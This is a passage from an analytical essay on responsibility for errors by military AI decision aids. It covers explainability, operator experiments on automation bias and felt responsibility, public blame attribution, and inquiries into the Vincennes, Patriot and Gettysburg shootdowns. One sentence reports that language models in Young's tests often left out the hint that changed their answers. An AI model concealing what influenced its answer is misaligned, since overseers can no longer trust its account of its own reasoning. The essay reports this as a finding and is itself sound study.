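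A force that deletes its old model versions, random seeds and prompts makes its own decisions harder to explain. Müller's term "shallow opacity" no longer quite fits once these files are gone, because the institution itself can no longer find out how a decision was made. It could have found out if it had kept them, so whoever set the deletion policy is answerable for the loss.

### Is explainable AI any use to soldiers?

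DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, helped to create this field by funding a programme on explainable AI from 2017 to 2021. The programme aimed to make models easier to explain without losing accuracy, and to help people understand them and trust them to the right degree. In *Explainable AI in the military domain*, Wood (2024) credits DARPA's projects with much of the field's visibility. The agency has since supported narrower projects such as In the Moment, which aims to help people make triage decisions in medical emergencies. Researchers have moved on to language models and their internal features, but the tests from 2026 show that the problem of faithfulness remains.

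Wood doubts that explanations help soldiers much in combat. Many autonomous weapons, such as missiles that home in on radar signals, follow simple rules and need no explaining. If a more complex weapon operates without supervision, nobody is there to read its explanations, and a list made beforehand of everything it might encounter would be too long to use.

Explanations could be dangerous even when a person is supervising. Wood cites an example from the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, in which a network's heat map showing evidence that a picture was of a Siberian husky was nearly the same as its heat map showing evidence that the picture was of a flute. A short explanation may leave out the factor that caused the error, and nobody has time for a long one in battle. Wood also fears that commanders will treat explanations as a substitute for knowing a system well, and will give the system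 to people who have barely trained with it.

The case for explanations rests on the user's duty to check a system's output. The ICRC wants users to be able to understand and challenge what these systems produce, which is difficult when they see only a score. If the software had shown the major that its score was based mainly on the chimney, she might have asked what else has a hot chimney before dawn, a question most people could answer even in eight minutes.

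This is a fair point, but it assumes that the explanation is faithful, and the bird experiment suggests that image explanations often are not. A misleading explanation could have led her to check the wrong thing. In a hurry, she would probably gain more from a warning that the software had confused ovens with workshops in testing, which testers could give without knowing why it did so. Explanations are more useful when planners have days to study a target and can compare several methods.

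Both sides agree that engineers benefit from explanation techniques. A report by FOI, the Swedish defence research agency, quoted by the Inclusive Design Research Centre, found them useful mainly for finding bugs. Wood is sceptical about using them in combat, but his scepticism does not extend to inquiries, since he says they can speed up troubleshooting after a mistake. He also assumes that forces are trying in good faith to follow the law. Where that is in doubt, outside investigators have more reason to want their own explanation tools.

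Even a perfect explanation would not fully settle who is to blame. If engineers proved a year later that the network had reacted to the chimney, that would help to show whether the developers had trained it badly, but not whether the major could have known on the morning of the strike what the network was reacting to. To determine that, the investigator would have to go back to the test reports, the screen and the eight minutes.

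## Experiments on operators and on people who assign blame

An investigator can establish what the major saw before the bakery strike and how long she had to decide, but judging her fairly also requires knowing how people usually behave in that position. Psychologists have studied this by putting volunteers, some of them cadets and officers, in charge of simulated drones and weapons, often with an AI adviser that is sometimes wrong. Other researchers have described a harmful decision to members of the public and asked whom they hold responsible. The major might feel that the software chose the building even if everyone else thinks she did.

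### Approval with only one option

Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026), in *Don't blame me*, had 274 online participants oversee a simulated delivery drone. Each participant watched ten 40-second flights. Thirty seconds into each flight, a sound signalled that there was a problem, such as bad weather, and that the participant had to take over. Ten seconds later the video stopped and six possible actions appeared on the screen. An AI greyed out none, two, four or five of them as unsafe, depending on the participant's group. Participants had up to seven seconds to pick one of the remaining actions or reject them all.

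In the first nine flights, the AI always left the right action available. In the tenth, every action ended in a crash, so every participant had a failure to judge. Participants then rated on a 7-point scale how much they agreed that they, the system and its developer were each responsible for the crash.

People with only one available action decided faster and more accurately than the other groups, but they felt less responsible for the crash, and felt that they had done less to cause it and had known less about it. Felt responsibility, accuracy and speed did not differ significantly among the groups with two, four and six actions. Participants held the developer about equally responsible in every group. According to the abstract, the same was true of the AI, but the results section reports a significant difference between the groups with one and six actions, so the finding about the AI is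 uncertain.

The gain in accuracy followed from the design. Since the one remaining action was always right in the first nine flights, people could go wrong only by rejecting it or running out of time, and they rejected it in 22 of about 700 decisions. The experiment therefore shows that a flawless AI does better when nobody can interfere with it, not that people oversee a system better when they have fewer options. Faas and colleagues acknowledge that, because performance improved only when the overseer had no meaningful choice left, it is unclear why anyone should require an overseer.

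Rejecting every action was not a real alternative in this task, because the drone was in trouble and needed some intervention. The major, by contrast, could have prevented the deaths by refusing. The operator of Simpson's imaginary ship gun, with a thousand drones seconds away, is much closer to the group with one action, because refusing to fire may sink the ship. Operators therefore seem to lack a real alternative to approval mainly when they are defending against fast attacks. But a headquarters could create the same problem in planned targeting by punishing officers who reject recommendations.

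The tenth flight also shows that felt responsibility differs from actual responsibility. No available action could have saved the drone, so the people with six actions had no more control over whether it crashed than the people with one. They felt more responsible anyway, presumably because they had made a choice that seemed to matter. People can also feel less responsible than they are. Even if the major feels that the software decided for her, she approved the strike and still has to explain why.

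Having two actions to choose from was enough to keep people feeling responsible, so a designer might be tempted to add a second button that nobody should ever press. Faas and colleagues warn against such "pseudo-choices". A military force that used them could tell an inquiry that its operator had a choice, and the operator might agree.

Most participants were inexperienced with drones, and their mistakes hurt nobody, so we cannot tell from their answers how a soldier would feel after a real death.

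### How much AI advice changes the feeling

The sense of agency is the feeling of making things happen through one's own actions. People asked to rate how responsible they feel may give the answer that makes them look good, so Salatino, Prével and colleagues (2023), in *Fire! Do Not Fire!*, also measured the sense of agency indirectly, by having participants estimate the time between an action and its effect. People judge this interval to be shorter when they act voluntarily than when they are passive, so a longer estimate suggests a weaker sense of agency.

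In one experiment, 31 Belgian cadets looked at a simulated radar display and decided whether to attack an enemy. Attacking could kill allied troops nearby, but if the cadets held fire, five allies would die. Sometimes the cadets decided unaided, sometimes a system processed the information for them, and sometimes it also recommended what to do. In an earlier flight simulation, Berberian and colleagues found that people's sense of agency weakened as automation took over more of the task.

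The same team then tested the effect of time pressure in Salatino, Prével and colleagues (2025), *The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction*. In the study, 36 Belgian cadets and officers played drone operators. In the hardest scenarios, they had to weigh the danger to civilians against the danger to allied troops. For each decision they had either 15 or 4 seconds, with or without AI advice, and afterward they rated their responsibility from −100 (not at all) to 100 (fully).

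Participants rated their own responsibility at 69 on average with AI advice and 75 without it. The average was 71 when they had four seconds to decide and 73 when they had 15. In the morally hard scenarios, the shorter limit lowered the average from 74 to 70. These differences are statistically significant but small on a scale that covers 200 points. Participants under time pressure with an AI adviser still felt largely responsible, and nothing in the results suggests that they thought the machine had made the decision. The feeling of responsibility might weaken further after months of routine approvals, or strengthen after a real death.

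Orders can also affect soldiers' sense of agency without any AI. *The effect of military training on the sense of agency* describes an experiment in which participants either chose freely whether to give another person a painful shock or followed an order. It extended earlier work in which civilians felt less agency under orders. According to *Neuro-cognitive specificities in prosocial disobedience*, a brain-imaging study from 2025, officer cadets had a weaker sense of agency than civilians when they disobeyed an order, even when they did so to spare someone. If officers come to treat a recommendation on an official screen as something like an order, rejecting it may also feel less like their own act. Nobody seems to have tested this directly.

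### When people follow wrong advice

People can feel responsible for a decision and still not check a recommendation. In drone-strike simulations by Holbrook, Holman and Clingo (2024), participants saw a rapid series of pictures marked as enemy or civilian. One picture then reappeared without its mark, and they had to remember whether it was enemy or civilian and decide whether to fire. After a robot gave its opinion, they could change their decision. The robot disagreed at random, but participants reversed most of the decisions it disagreed with, and their accuracy fell considerably.

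Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries in 2022 and published the results in 2024. Respondents had to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones by the shape of the wings and tail. They had seven or ten seconds, received advice from an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. People who knew a little about AI were the most prone to automation bias. Those who knew the least were slightly averse to algorithms, and those who knew the most were better calibrated.

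Both experiments used civilians. In 2025, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin repeated the aircraft task with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey (*What is Human in Judgment*, 2026). In the easier trials, where participants could check the aircraft against a guide, cadets switched to a wrong answer on an algorithm's advice in 3.9% of cases, compared with 9.0% for the comparison group.

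Those percentages understate the danger because the totals include trials in which the advice was right. When Kahn and colleagues looked only at trials with wrong advice and adjusted for differences between the groups, they estimated that cadets followed it 8.3% of the time and the public 18.2%. A commander would probably want this second pair of figures, since they describe what happens once the software has made a mistake.

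Kahn and colleagues think military education and AI training may explain the cadets' advantage. The cadets changed their answers almost twice as often when told that an adviser had been extensively tested as when told it was still in testing (8.5% against 4.6%), which is a sensible way to use advice. But they were also better at the task from the start, answering 77% of practice questions correctly against the public's 52%. They took part three years after the public, when chatbots had become common, and all came from one country. The statistical model adjusts for practice scores and knowledge of AI, but it cannot separate the effect of West Point from everything else that distinguishes its students.

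The study also reports that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials, but this figure is hard to interpret. Such a rate would be alarming in air defence, where ignoring a correct identification can kill an airliner's passengers. Kahn and colleagues say they counted only trials in which the advice contradicted the participant's first answer. However, 236 cadets with five easy trials each, and a four-in-nine chance of AI advice, would produce about 524 trials with such advice, whether or not it contradicted the first answer. That is close to the reported total of 516, so the count may include many people who kept their answer because the algorithm already agreed with them. Kahn and colleagues also caution that someone who keeps an answer may simply be confident in it.

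Australian researchers found no automation bias in an experiment with 81 trainee officers. In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues showed the trainees short clips of a stranger approaching friendly troops. The trainees controlled a simulated remote weapon and had to decide whether to shoot. Some clips had boxes labelling the objects on screen, like those of a commercial vision system, and the labels were sometimes wrong. Correct and incorrect labels both made no detectable difference to whether the trainees shot.

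In *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues (2026) limit this conclusion to fairly simple situations in which people trust their own eyes. The study had 81 participants, so it could have missed a modest effect. The software only labelled objects, such as a rifle or a phone, and gave no instructions to shoot.

People may defer mainly when they cannot check a recommendation, which would explain these results. Holbrook's participants had only a fading memory of a picture, the West Point cadets had a guide to the aircraft, and the Australian trainees could see the rifle or the phone for themselves. The studies also differ in other ways, so this explanation is plausible but not established. If it is correct, opacity makes automation bias more likely by removing the evidence a person could use to check a recommendation.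 The major had little more than a score to go on, so her situation was closer to that of Holbrook's participants than to that of the Australian trainees.

### Advice that people make their own

Most of these participants spent only a few minutes with their adviser. In *Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025), 62 American cadets worked with an adviser for three months during a military course. The adviser was a humanoid robot for 41 of them and a human for the other 21. Each cadet then faced a choice among five options in a hypothetical war. Saving every civilian would result in the deaths of about six million soldiers, and saving every soldier would result in the deaths of about four million civilians. The other three options were compromises between these two.

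The adviser recommended minimising total deaths, which meant sacrificing civilians. Of the 41 cadets advised by a robot, 20 changed their choice, as did 10 of the 21 advised by a human. The adviser then recommended the opposite, minimising civilian deaths, and 28 of these 30 cadets changed again. No control group answered the question repeatedly without advice, so some of the changes may have come from reconsidering it. But the robot was about as persuasive as the human, even though several cadets wrote that they did not trust a computer's morals.

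Hardly any of the cadets said they were simply doing what the adviser told them, and such remarks never exceeded 8% of their explanations. They wrote instead about saving the most lives or protecting the innocent, and may well have believed these were their own reasons.

This matters for answerability because an officer could sincerely explain her decision to an inquiry without mentioning that software had suggested it, much as the language models in Young's tests often left out the hint that had changed their answer. Investigators would need to know what she thought before she saw the recommendation. A force could record this by asking for her assessment first, when there is time.

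### Does haste make people more dependent?

Evidence from civilian tasks suggests that time pressure can make people worse at catching an automated system's mistakes. Salatino and colleagues describe an experiment by Tatasciore and Loft in which participants assigned unmanned vehicles to missions with the help of automated advice. Participants caught fewer of the automation's mistakes when they had 12 seconds for each decision than when they had 25. In an experiment by Rieger and Manzey, people screened luggage in either 4.5 or 9 seconds. They did worse with less time whether or not they had automated help, so the result does not show that time pressure made them more dependent on it.

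Salatino and colleagues expected haste to make soldiers rely more on the AI, and they interpret the lower responsibility ratings as support for this. But lower ratings do not show that participants accepted more bad advice. The researchers report how often participants attacked, which depended on the type of scenario, but do not compare how often participants followed the AI at the two speeds.

*Split-Second Decisions*, a preprint about a closely related experiment with cadets and officers, does make this comparison. The AI sometimes gave obviously wrong advice. Participants made more wrong and morally questionable choices when the AI recommended them, but time pressure did not increase this effect. They felt less responsible when working with the AI, especially under time pressure, though they seemed to take back more responsibility when its advice was wrong.

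The result counts against the idea that people always obey a machine more when they have less time. Perhaps people notice an obvious mistake in a moment but might still miss a subtler one. The longer time limit may also have been too short for a careful check already, so shortening it changed little. None of these experiments compares eight minutes with an afternoon, or has people approve recommendations all day. They are therefore better evidence about the last seconds of a missile attack than about a headquarters that demands 40 strikes a day.

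The *Split-Second Decisions* supplement reports that, before the experiment, five expert officers reviewed the scenarios that became its 15 hardest and chose to attack only 20% of the time. In the experiment with 15-second and four-second limits, participants attacked in 60% of the morally hard trials. The matching design suggests that the two experiments used the same scenarios. If so, the participants attacked three times as often as the experts. The difference might be due to inexperience or to having only seconds to decide. In either case, the force that chose the operators and set the time limit would share responsibility for the result.

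### Whom the public holds responsible

The reactions of outsiders matter because families, voters and journalists put pressure on investigators. They also matter in court. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) points out that legal decisions about causation often rest on everyday common sense. Researchers usually study these reactions with vignettes, short stories that are identical except for one detail, such as whether a human or an AI made the decision.

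In 2019 Bertram Malle and colleagues published three survey studies about a possible strike on a terrorist compound. Launching the strike would endanger a child, and cancelling it would risk a terrorist attack. A human drone pilot, an autonomous drone or an AI made the decision. *Low-rank human-like agents are trusted more and blamed less in human-autonomy teaming* recounts that people blamed the human pilot far more for cancelling the strike than for launching it, but blamed the machines about equally for either decision. Malle and colleagues suggest that people see a pilot as part of a chain of command, so a pilot who launches an approved strike has a justification that a machine lacks.

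This could put pressure on an officer who doubts a recommendation. If she rejects it and an attack follows, people may judge her harshly, though they would have forgiven her for accepting it. Many respondents also found the question about machines odd. Only 72% were comfortable making moral judgements about the AI and 51% about the drone, and the comparison uses only their answers.

Kneer and Christen (2024), in *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions*, tested Sparrow's example of the surrendering soldiers. They recruited online workers in the United States, Japan and Germany and kept 307 after attention checks and other exclusions. In their version, a general sends an aircraft to attack an enemy factory, and the pilot bombs the soldiers instead. Roughly half read that the pilot was an experienced human, and the rest that it was an AI "fully capable of taking its own decisions".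 All participants rated the pilot's and the general's moral responsibility from 1 (not responsible at all) to 7 (completely responsible).

The effect of replacing the human pilot appears below as Cohen's *d*, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the answers. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

| Effect of sending the AI pilot | United States | Japan | Germany |
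|---|---|---|---|
| The pilot seems less responsible | 0.62 | 0.80 | 1.22 |
| The general seems more responsible | 0.58 | 0.70 | 0.73 |

The average responsibility that people assigned to the pilot and the general together did not change significantly. Participants seem to have moved some of the responsibility up the chain of command, as many critics of Matthias and Sparrow think they should. In the United States and Germany, people clearly held the general responsible only when he had sent the AI. (One passage in the article says that people partly "exculpate" humans higher up the chain when they work with an autonomous system. The ratings show the opposite, although a general who sent the AI still received less blame than a human pilot who dropped the bomb himself.)

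Participants also held the AI itself responsible, with an average rating above the midpoint of the scale. Sparrow expected people to resist this idea, and almost all philosophers would reject it. If the AI's share of responsibility belongs to nobody, the humans in the AI version together bear less responsibility than the pilot and general in the human version. So the steady total may conceal a version of the gap that Sparrow described.

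The experiment measures what people think, so it cannot settle who deserves blame. Participants were also told that the machine makes its own decisions, which Wood and Rebera would dispute about any real weapon. The crime in the story is deliberate, so the results may not apply to a classifier that mistakes ovens for a rocket workshop. Participants read one story on a screen, and no one's career or freedom depended on their answers. Officers on a court-martial panel would hear evidence for days and discuss it with each other.

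Other research on blaming machines has produced mixed results. *Low-rank human-like agents are trusted more and blamed less in human-autonomy teaming* cites one study in which people held an autonomous car less responsible than a human driver for an equally serious accident, and another in which they judged a crash more harshly when the car was automated. Small changes in the scenario may determine the result.

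### Do operators become scapegoats?

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who absorbs the blame for a system they barely controlled, much as the front of a car absorbs the force of a crash. The general in Kneer and Christen's story doesn't fit this description, because he could decide whether to send the aircraft. The major might fit it better, and so might the operator who had five milliseconds for each drone.

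The closest evidence comes from banking. Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, ran four studies with 302, 602, 296 and 601 participants. Participants read about a team of either two humans or a human and an AI that had made a mistake in processing loans, such as discriminating against applicants. They were not told which member had caused the mistake. On a 100-point scale, they gave the human 7 to 14 points more responsibility when the teammate was an AI, with effect sizes from 0.24 to 0.71.

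The effect appeared even when participants imagined themselves as the human, although one might expect them to blame the AI because people usually protect their own reputation. Nyilasy and colleagues found that the effect arose because participants thought the AI had less freedom to act. Beliefs about whether the AI had a mind did not explain it. The researchers did not preregister their analysis plan, but the result held across all four studies.

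This is a tendency to blame the nearest human when the facts are unclear, and operators have reason to fear it. The blame may still be fair. If an AI cannot be responsible for anything, the human in a mixed team has nobody to share responsibility with, so a higher responsibility rating may be reasonable. People make her a scapegoat when they blame her for a mistake she could neither have known about nor prevented. Readers of the bank stories cannot tell whether that was the case.

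These findings can be reconciled with the Belgian experiments, in which soldiers felt less responsible when an AI helped them, because the comparisons differ. The Belgian experiments compared working with an AI to working alone, while Nyilasy's participants judged someone who worked either with an AI or with another person. Both results make sense if an AI takes away a little of a person's sense of responsibility, but less than a human colleague would. The major may therefore feel slightly less responsible because of the software, while outsiders may hold her more responsible than if an analyst had given her the same wrong advice.

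It is harder to say whether outsiders would be more lenient toward someone who had no real choice. Nyilasy's explanation suggests that they might, since people seem to assign less responsibility to those who had less freedom. But they would have to know how little choice the person had, and an army's statement that "an officer approved the strike" is true whether the officer had three days and six options or seven seconds and a single button.

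The questionnaires also limit whom participants can blame. Kneer and Christen asked about a pilot and a general, and Nyilasy and colleagues about two teammates. Faas and colleagues included the developer but, as they acknowledge, left out the organisation that had put the drone into service. In none of these studies could participants blame a tester who kept quiet about ovens, or a headquarters that wanted 40 strikes a day. A better experiment would describe the bakery strike to two groups and tell only one of them about the eight minutes, the quota and the test report. If that group blamed the major much less, the result would suggest that whoever controls the first public account of a strike can strongly influence who is blamed for it.

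## Inquiries into air-defence errors made in seconds

The people in these experiments judged a pilot or a bank employee from a short written story, whereas military investigators have had radar recordings, witnesses and months to judge real crews who fired at the wrong aircraft. In 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner. In 2003 American Patriot batteries destroyed two friendly jets during the invasion of Iraq. In 2024 the cruiser *Gettysburg* shot down a US Navy fighter over the Red Sea.

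The software in all three cases mostly followed rules written by engineers, which sorted aircraft and missiles by speed, height, direction and their reply to an electronic challenge. The cases therefore show how haste and complexity affect responsibility when nobody has to interpret a learning system.

### How many seconds a ship has

A missile that skims the waves stays below a ship's horizon until it is close. Radar waves bend slightly around the Earth, and engineers estimate that a radar can first detect a target at a distance of about 4.12 × (√*h*₁ + √*h*₂) kilometres, where *h*₁ and *h*₂ are the heights of the radar and the target in metres. For a radar 20 metres up and a missile flying at 5 metres, this gives 4.12 × (4.47 + 2.24), or about 28 km. A missile covers that distance in 92 seconds at 300 metres per second, slightly below the speed of sound, and in 32 seconds at 850 metres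 per second.

The crew cannot spend all of this time deciding. Suppose the radar takes 10 seconds to confirm the missile's track, the ship's interceptor averages 1,000 metres per second, and it has to hit the missile at least 5 km away so that debris does not reach the ship. The slower missile gets to the 5 km point after 75 seconds. Subtracting 10 seconds for tracking and 5 for the interceptor's flight leaves the crew 60 seconds to decide. Against the faster missile, they have 12 seconds. A careful captain would also want time for a second shot in case the first one misses, and finding out whether it missed takes perhaps 5 seconds.

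| Missile speed | From horizon to ship | Left to decide, one shot | Left to decide, with time for a second shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 m/s | 92 seconds | 60 seconds | 47 seconds |
| 850 m/s | 32 seconds | 12 seconds | None (7 seconds too few) |

The figures for tracking and interceptors are illustrative, and an aircraft overhead could detect the missile earlier, but the figures show roughly where human control ends. In 60 seconds an officer can challenge the aircraft by radio, ask another ship what its radar shows, and check the aircraft's height again before deciding. In 12 seconds she can do little more than veto a shot that the software has prepared. If four fast missiles arrive together, she has three seconds for each, which is too short even for a veto.

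The power to veto a recommendation is also a weaker safeguard than it seems. Amoroso and colleagues want people to act as a fail-safe who catches the machine's errors, which requires the officer to have information that the software lacks. They also point out that someone who overrides a recommendation takes the blame if she is wrong, while someone who accepts it can blame the machine. An officer has even less reason to object when she has 12 seconds to decide and a ship full of sailors to protect.

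### Giving permission in advance

When nobody has time to decide or veto, the only human decision is whether to have the automatic mode switched on. A crew typically authorises such a mode by setting conditions. The software may fire, for example, at anything that flies above a certain speed and below a certain height, heads for the ship, and fails to identify itself as friendly. Rules of engagement from higher command limit when the captain may activate it. Someone can also add a manual lock. One of the *Vincennes*'s two rapid-fire guns for last-ditch defence was broken on the day she shot down the airliner. The other was in automatic mode with "hold fire" on, so a person still had to release it. (Neither gun played a part in the shooting.)

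Patriot, the US Army's main air-defence missile system, has a semi-automatic mode, in which the crew has to approve a launch, and an automatic mode, in which the software launches unless the crew stops it. John Hawley, a psychologist who first worked on Patriot in the late 1970s, describes both modes in *Patriot Wars* (2017), a report for the think tank CNAS.

Whoever chooses the mode has minutes or days to think about it, so this is the kind of earlier choice to which responsibility can be traced. An inquiry can ask what that person knew about friendly and civilian aircraft nearby, and whether the conditions would have excluded them.

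### *Vincennes* and Iran Air 655

On July 3, 1988, the *Vincennes* was fighting small Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when an Airbus took off for Dubai from Bandar Abbas, an airport that the Iranian air force also used. About seven minutes later, two missiles from the ship hit the plane, killing some 290 people.

The ship's Aegis system, which combines radar, computers and weapons control, had recorded the incident on tape. Rear Admiral William Fogarty compared these tapes with what the crew had reported for the U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988).

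| | Recorded by Aegis at launch | Reported by the ship afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Height | 12,950 feet and climbing | 7,800 feet and descending |
| Speed | 385 knots | 445 knots |
| Transponder signal | Mode III, which civilian and military aircraft both use | Mode II, which only military aircraft use |
| Type of aircraft | Aegis could not identify types | F-14 fighter |

The mistake about the fighter probably began with the range setting on the device that reads transponder signals. An operator selected the Airbus on his screen as it left Bandar Abbas, but he had to move the device's range by hand, and it stayed pointed at the airport for almost 90 seconds. Fogarty thought that the device had picked up a reply from a military aircraft on the ground, with help from weather that carried signals unusually far. The operator announced a possible F-14, and most of his colleagues accepted this.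 One officer jumped up and said "possible COMAIR", meaning a commercial aircraft, and the captain, Will Rogers, raised a hand to acknowledge him.

In the last half-minute another operator kept calling out that the aircraft was descending, although his own screen must have shown it climbing. Navy medical experts suggested "scenario fulfillment" as an explanation, in which people convinced of a story unconsciously distort whatever contradicts it. Rogers's chief adviser on air threats passed the reports on without looking at the console in front of him. The large displays Rogers relied on did not show height.

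How long Rogers had to decide depends on where the count starts. General George Crist, who reviewed the findings, counted 7 minutes and 5 seconds from the first radar contact to the decision to fire. That cannot be quite right, because Fogarty's timeline puts the missiles' impact only 3 seconds after that point, and they must have flown for about 20 seconds. Rogers knew of a possible threat for about 3 minutes and 40 seconds. Crist thought he really had less than a minute to decide, and the false reports of a descent began only 20 to 30 seconds before his decision.

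Distraction seems to explain the error on the *Vincennes* better than lack of time does. Even 20 seconds is long enough to read a number from a screen, if somebody thinks to look. The crew of the frigate *Sides*, about 18 miles away, tracked the same aircraft, and her captain judged it harmless. His task was easier because the aircraft was not heading for his ship and he was not in a gun battle. The *Vincennes* was making hard turns at 30 knots to keep her one working main gun on the boats, and books and equipment were falling off the desks.

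Laboratory findings about automation bias, the tendency to trust software too much, do not explain why the USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655. The ship's Aegis system had the airliner's correct altitude, but the crew got it wrong. Fogarty concluded that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the Aegis data.

Fogarty found no negligence or culpable conduct and recommended no discipline. Crist agreed about Rogers but sent the air-threat adviser a letter of censure for not checking what he told his captain. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, objected to the letter, and the defence secretary had it withdrawn. Crist thought the false report that the aircraft was descending "may have been pivotal", while Crowe doubted that the correct height would have changed the outcome.

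The reviewers also blamed Iran. Fogarty wrote that Iran had to share responsibility because it let an airliner fly near a battle, and Crowe assigned Iran the principal responsibility. This is hard to accept in full, because the airliner was climbing normally within its assigned corridor, and Fogarty himself found that the ship's radio warnings did not make clear which aircraft they addressed. The pilot was probably also too busy to monitor the distress frequency. In 1992 Crowe acknowledged on American television that the *Vincennes* had been in Iranian waters when it fired. If Rogers had followed the gunboats there without needing to, then he was partly responsible for the haste, and the inquiry made too much allowance for how few minutes he had.

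### Patriot in 2003

The Patriot crews in Iraq in 2003 were under pressure because they expected ballistic missiles, which leave little time for discussion. On March 22, one crew shot down a British Tornado returning to base, killing both men on board. The crew's radar display had shown the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar transmitters, coming straight at them, and it had not replied to an electronic challenge. According to the UK Ministry of Defence, it met all the criteria, and the crew fired in self-defence under their rules of engagement. In a later incident, another battery shot down an American F/A-18 that had seemed to be a ballistic missile, killing the pilot. Arms Control Wonk's *Patriot Performance in Iraq* names him as Lieutenant Nathan White.

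The Tornado's system for identifying itself as friendly had failed. A warning light should have told its crew, but a power failure had disabled that too, according to a press account in the AI Incident Database. The same account puts the aircraft 16 miles from the battery, or "one minute's flying time". Covering that distance in a minute would require a speed of 960 miles an hour, which is implausible for a jet coming in to land, so one of the figures is probably imprecise. The Royal Air Force's board of inquiry also said the Patriot crew had about a minute to decide. The board thought that if the crew had waited, the Tornado's changing flight path would probably have led the software to reclassify it. But waiting would have been a bad idea if the symbol had been correct.

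FlightGlobal reported that parts of the crew's communications equipment were still on the way to the Gulf, so the battery operated in "autonomous mode". The term here seems to mean that the battery was out of contact with its headquarters, not that the software was making the decisions.

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, reviewed the whole campaign. Patriot batteries engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended, and at least eight engagements succeeded. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the same month. The board put the ratio of friendly to enemy objects at 4,000 to one, though its own figures give nearly 4,600 to one.

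This ratio makes even a very low error rate dangerous. Two friendly aircraft out of 41,000 sorties is about one in 20,000, which would look good in testing. But two of the 11 objects that the batteries fired on were friendly, and the U.S. Army Research Laboratory called that share, 18%, unacceptable. A crew member looking at a hostile symbol needed to know the second figure, but her training had probably encouraged her to think of the first. The board found that the operating procedure was "largely automatic" and that the Army had trained crews to trust the software. An Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) added that 12 years of training on ballistic missiles had let officers' skills at tracking other aircraft "atrophy".

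Neither country's inquiry blamed the operators. Caplin (2004), a British defence minister, told Parliament that misidentification was the immediate cause but that "no single cause was to blame". The RAF board criticised the rules of engagement, the firing doctrine and the training. The Defense Science Board, whose public summary named no individual, criticised the identification system, the poor communication between air-defence units, and how Patriot's software and procedures worked.

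These findings seem fair to the crew, but they leave out the people who wrote the rules and chose the procedures. The board said that the identification system's failure was "not exactly a surprise", since it had performed badly in many exercises, and was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. So someone had known about the danger for years and had time to act. An inquiry could have asked who refused the money for the repair or gave it a low priority. That person's share of the blame might be small, because budgets always leave some faults unrepaired, but it would not depend on events in the last minute.

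The board recommended giving operators more control, but acknowledged that a largely automatic procedure would be necessary under heavy missile attack. It criticised commanders for using a setting meant for such attacks in a war with only nine enemy missiles among tens of thousands of friendly flights. They could have changed the setting before the first flight took off, or after the Tornado was lost.

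### *Gettysburg* in 2024

The cruiser *Gettysburg* was in charge of air defence for the carrier *Harry S. Truman* and its escorts when the group began striking Houthi forces in Yemen in December 2024. The Houthis responded with drones and anti-ship missiles sooner than the crew expected. Early on December 22, local time, the crew fired missiles at two F/A-18s returning to land on the carrier. The two airmen in the first jet ejected moments before a missile hit it. The second missile passed one or two plane lengths behind the other jet.

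The ship's systems had labelled the jets "unknown" instead of "friendly", and her crew, who thought all their own aircraft had landed, mistook the first one for a Houthi cruise missile. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) draws on the Navy's 152-page investigation to explain how this happened. Link 16, the network through which ships and aircraft share their positions, had been down for about three hours that evening. The system for identifying friendly aircraft had been failing for weeks, and The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that the sailors on duty did not know it was not working. The ship had also reduced her radar coverage to let a helicopter land, and restored it only shortly before the shooting.

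These were ordinary faults in systems that engineers understand well, but the sailors in the control room could not see them. In Wood and Rebera's terms, the equipment was opaque in practice. People can lose track of what their equipment is showing them even when it does not use machine learning.

The crew fired both missiles within about a minute. Somebody then called over the radio, "Stop shooting at us," but the battle watch captain gave no order to cease fire for almost five minutes. The Navy redacted much of the investigation, and the published accounts do not give the time the cruiser's captain had to decide on the first shot. If he thought he was facing a slow cruise missile, the calculation above suggests he had a minute at most. However, the jets had taken off from a ship in his own group, and the confusion about where they were had built up over hours. The cruiser had spent only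 seven of the previous 45 days with the carrier, and her officers had not helped plan that day's strikes.

This time the investigators blamed people, mainly the captain, whose decision was "neither reasonable nor prudent", according to Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps from Truman CSG* (2025). They said he could have understood and reduced the risks from the broken equipment and the poorly prepared crew. They also faulted people throughout the chain of command for failing to speak up and for relying too much on the ship's technology, and said action "at multiple levels" could have prevented the shooting. Vice Admiral George Wikoff, the fleet commander, wrote that he had failed to assess how much risk the group had accumulated.

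It is unclear what followed from this. The Navy relieved the captain, Justin Hodges, about a month later. The Washington Times (2025) notes that he had completed a standard two-year tour and that the report does not state whether the Navy removed him for cause. A senior officer told reporters that all the operators involved had faced "accountability actions" but declined to make them public. The airmen had apparently doubted that anyone would answer for the shooting. Investigators found them upset that nobody was acting to prevent another, and an account by the first jet's pilot appeared on social media.

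The Navy's public summary, U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), was also less complete than the investigation itself. It listed too little joint training, too little "forceful backup" on the cruiser and a lack of cohesion in the group. It did not mention the faulty identification system or Link 16, so anyone who read only the summary would think the error was entirely human. But Navy officers told reporters that the identification fault affected ships across the fleet, and that the service had spent over $55 million correcting problems with Aegis.

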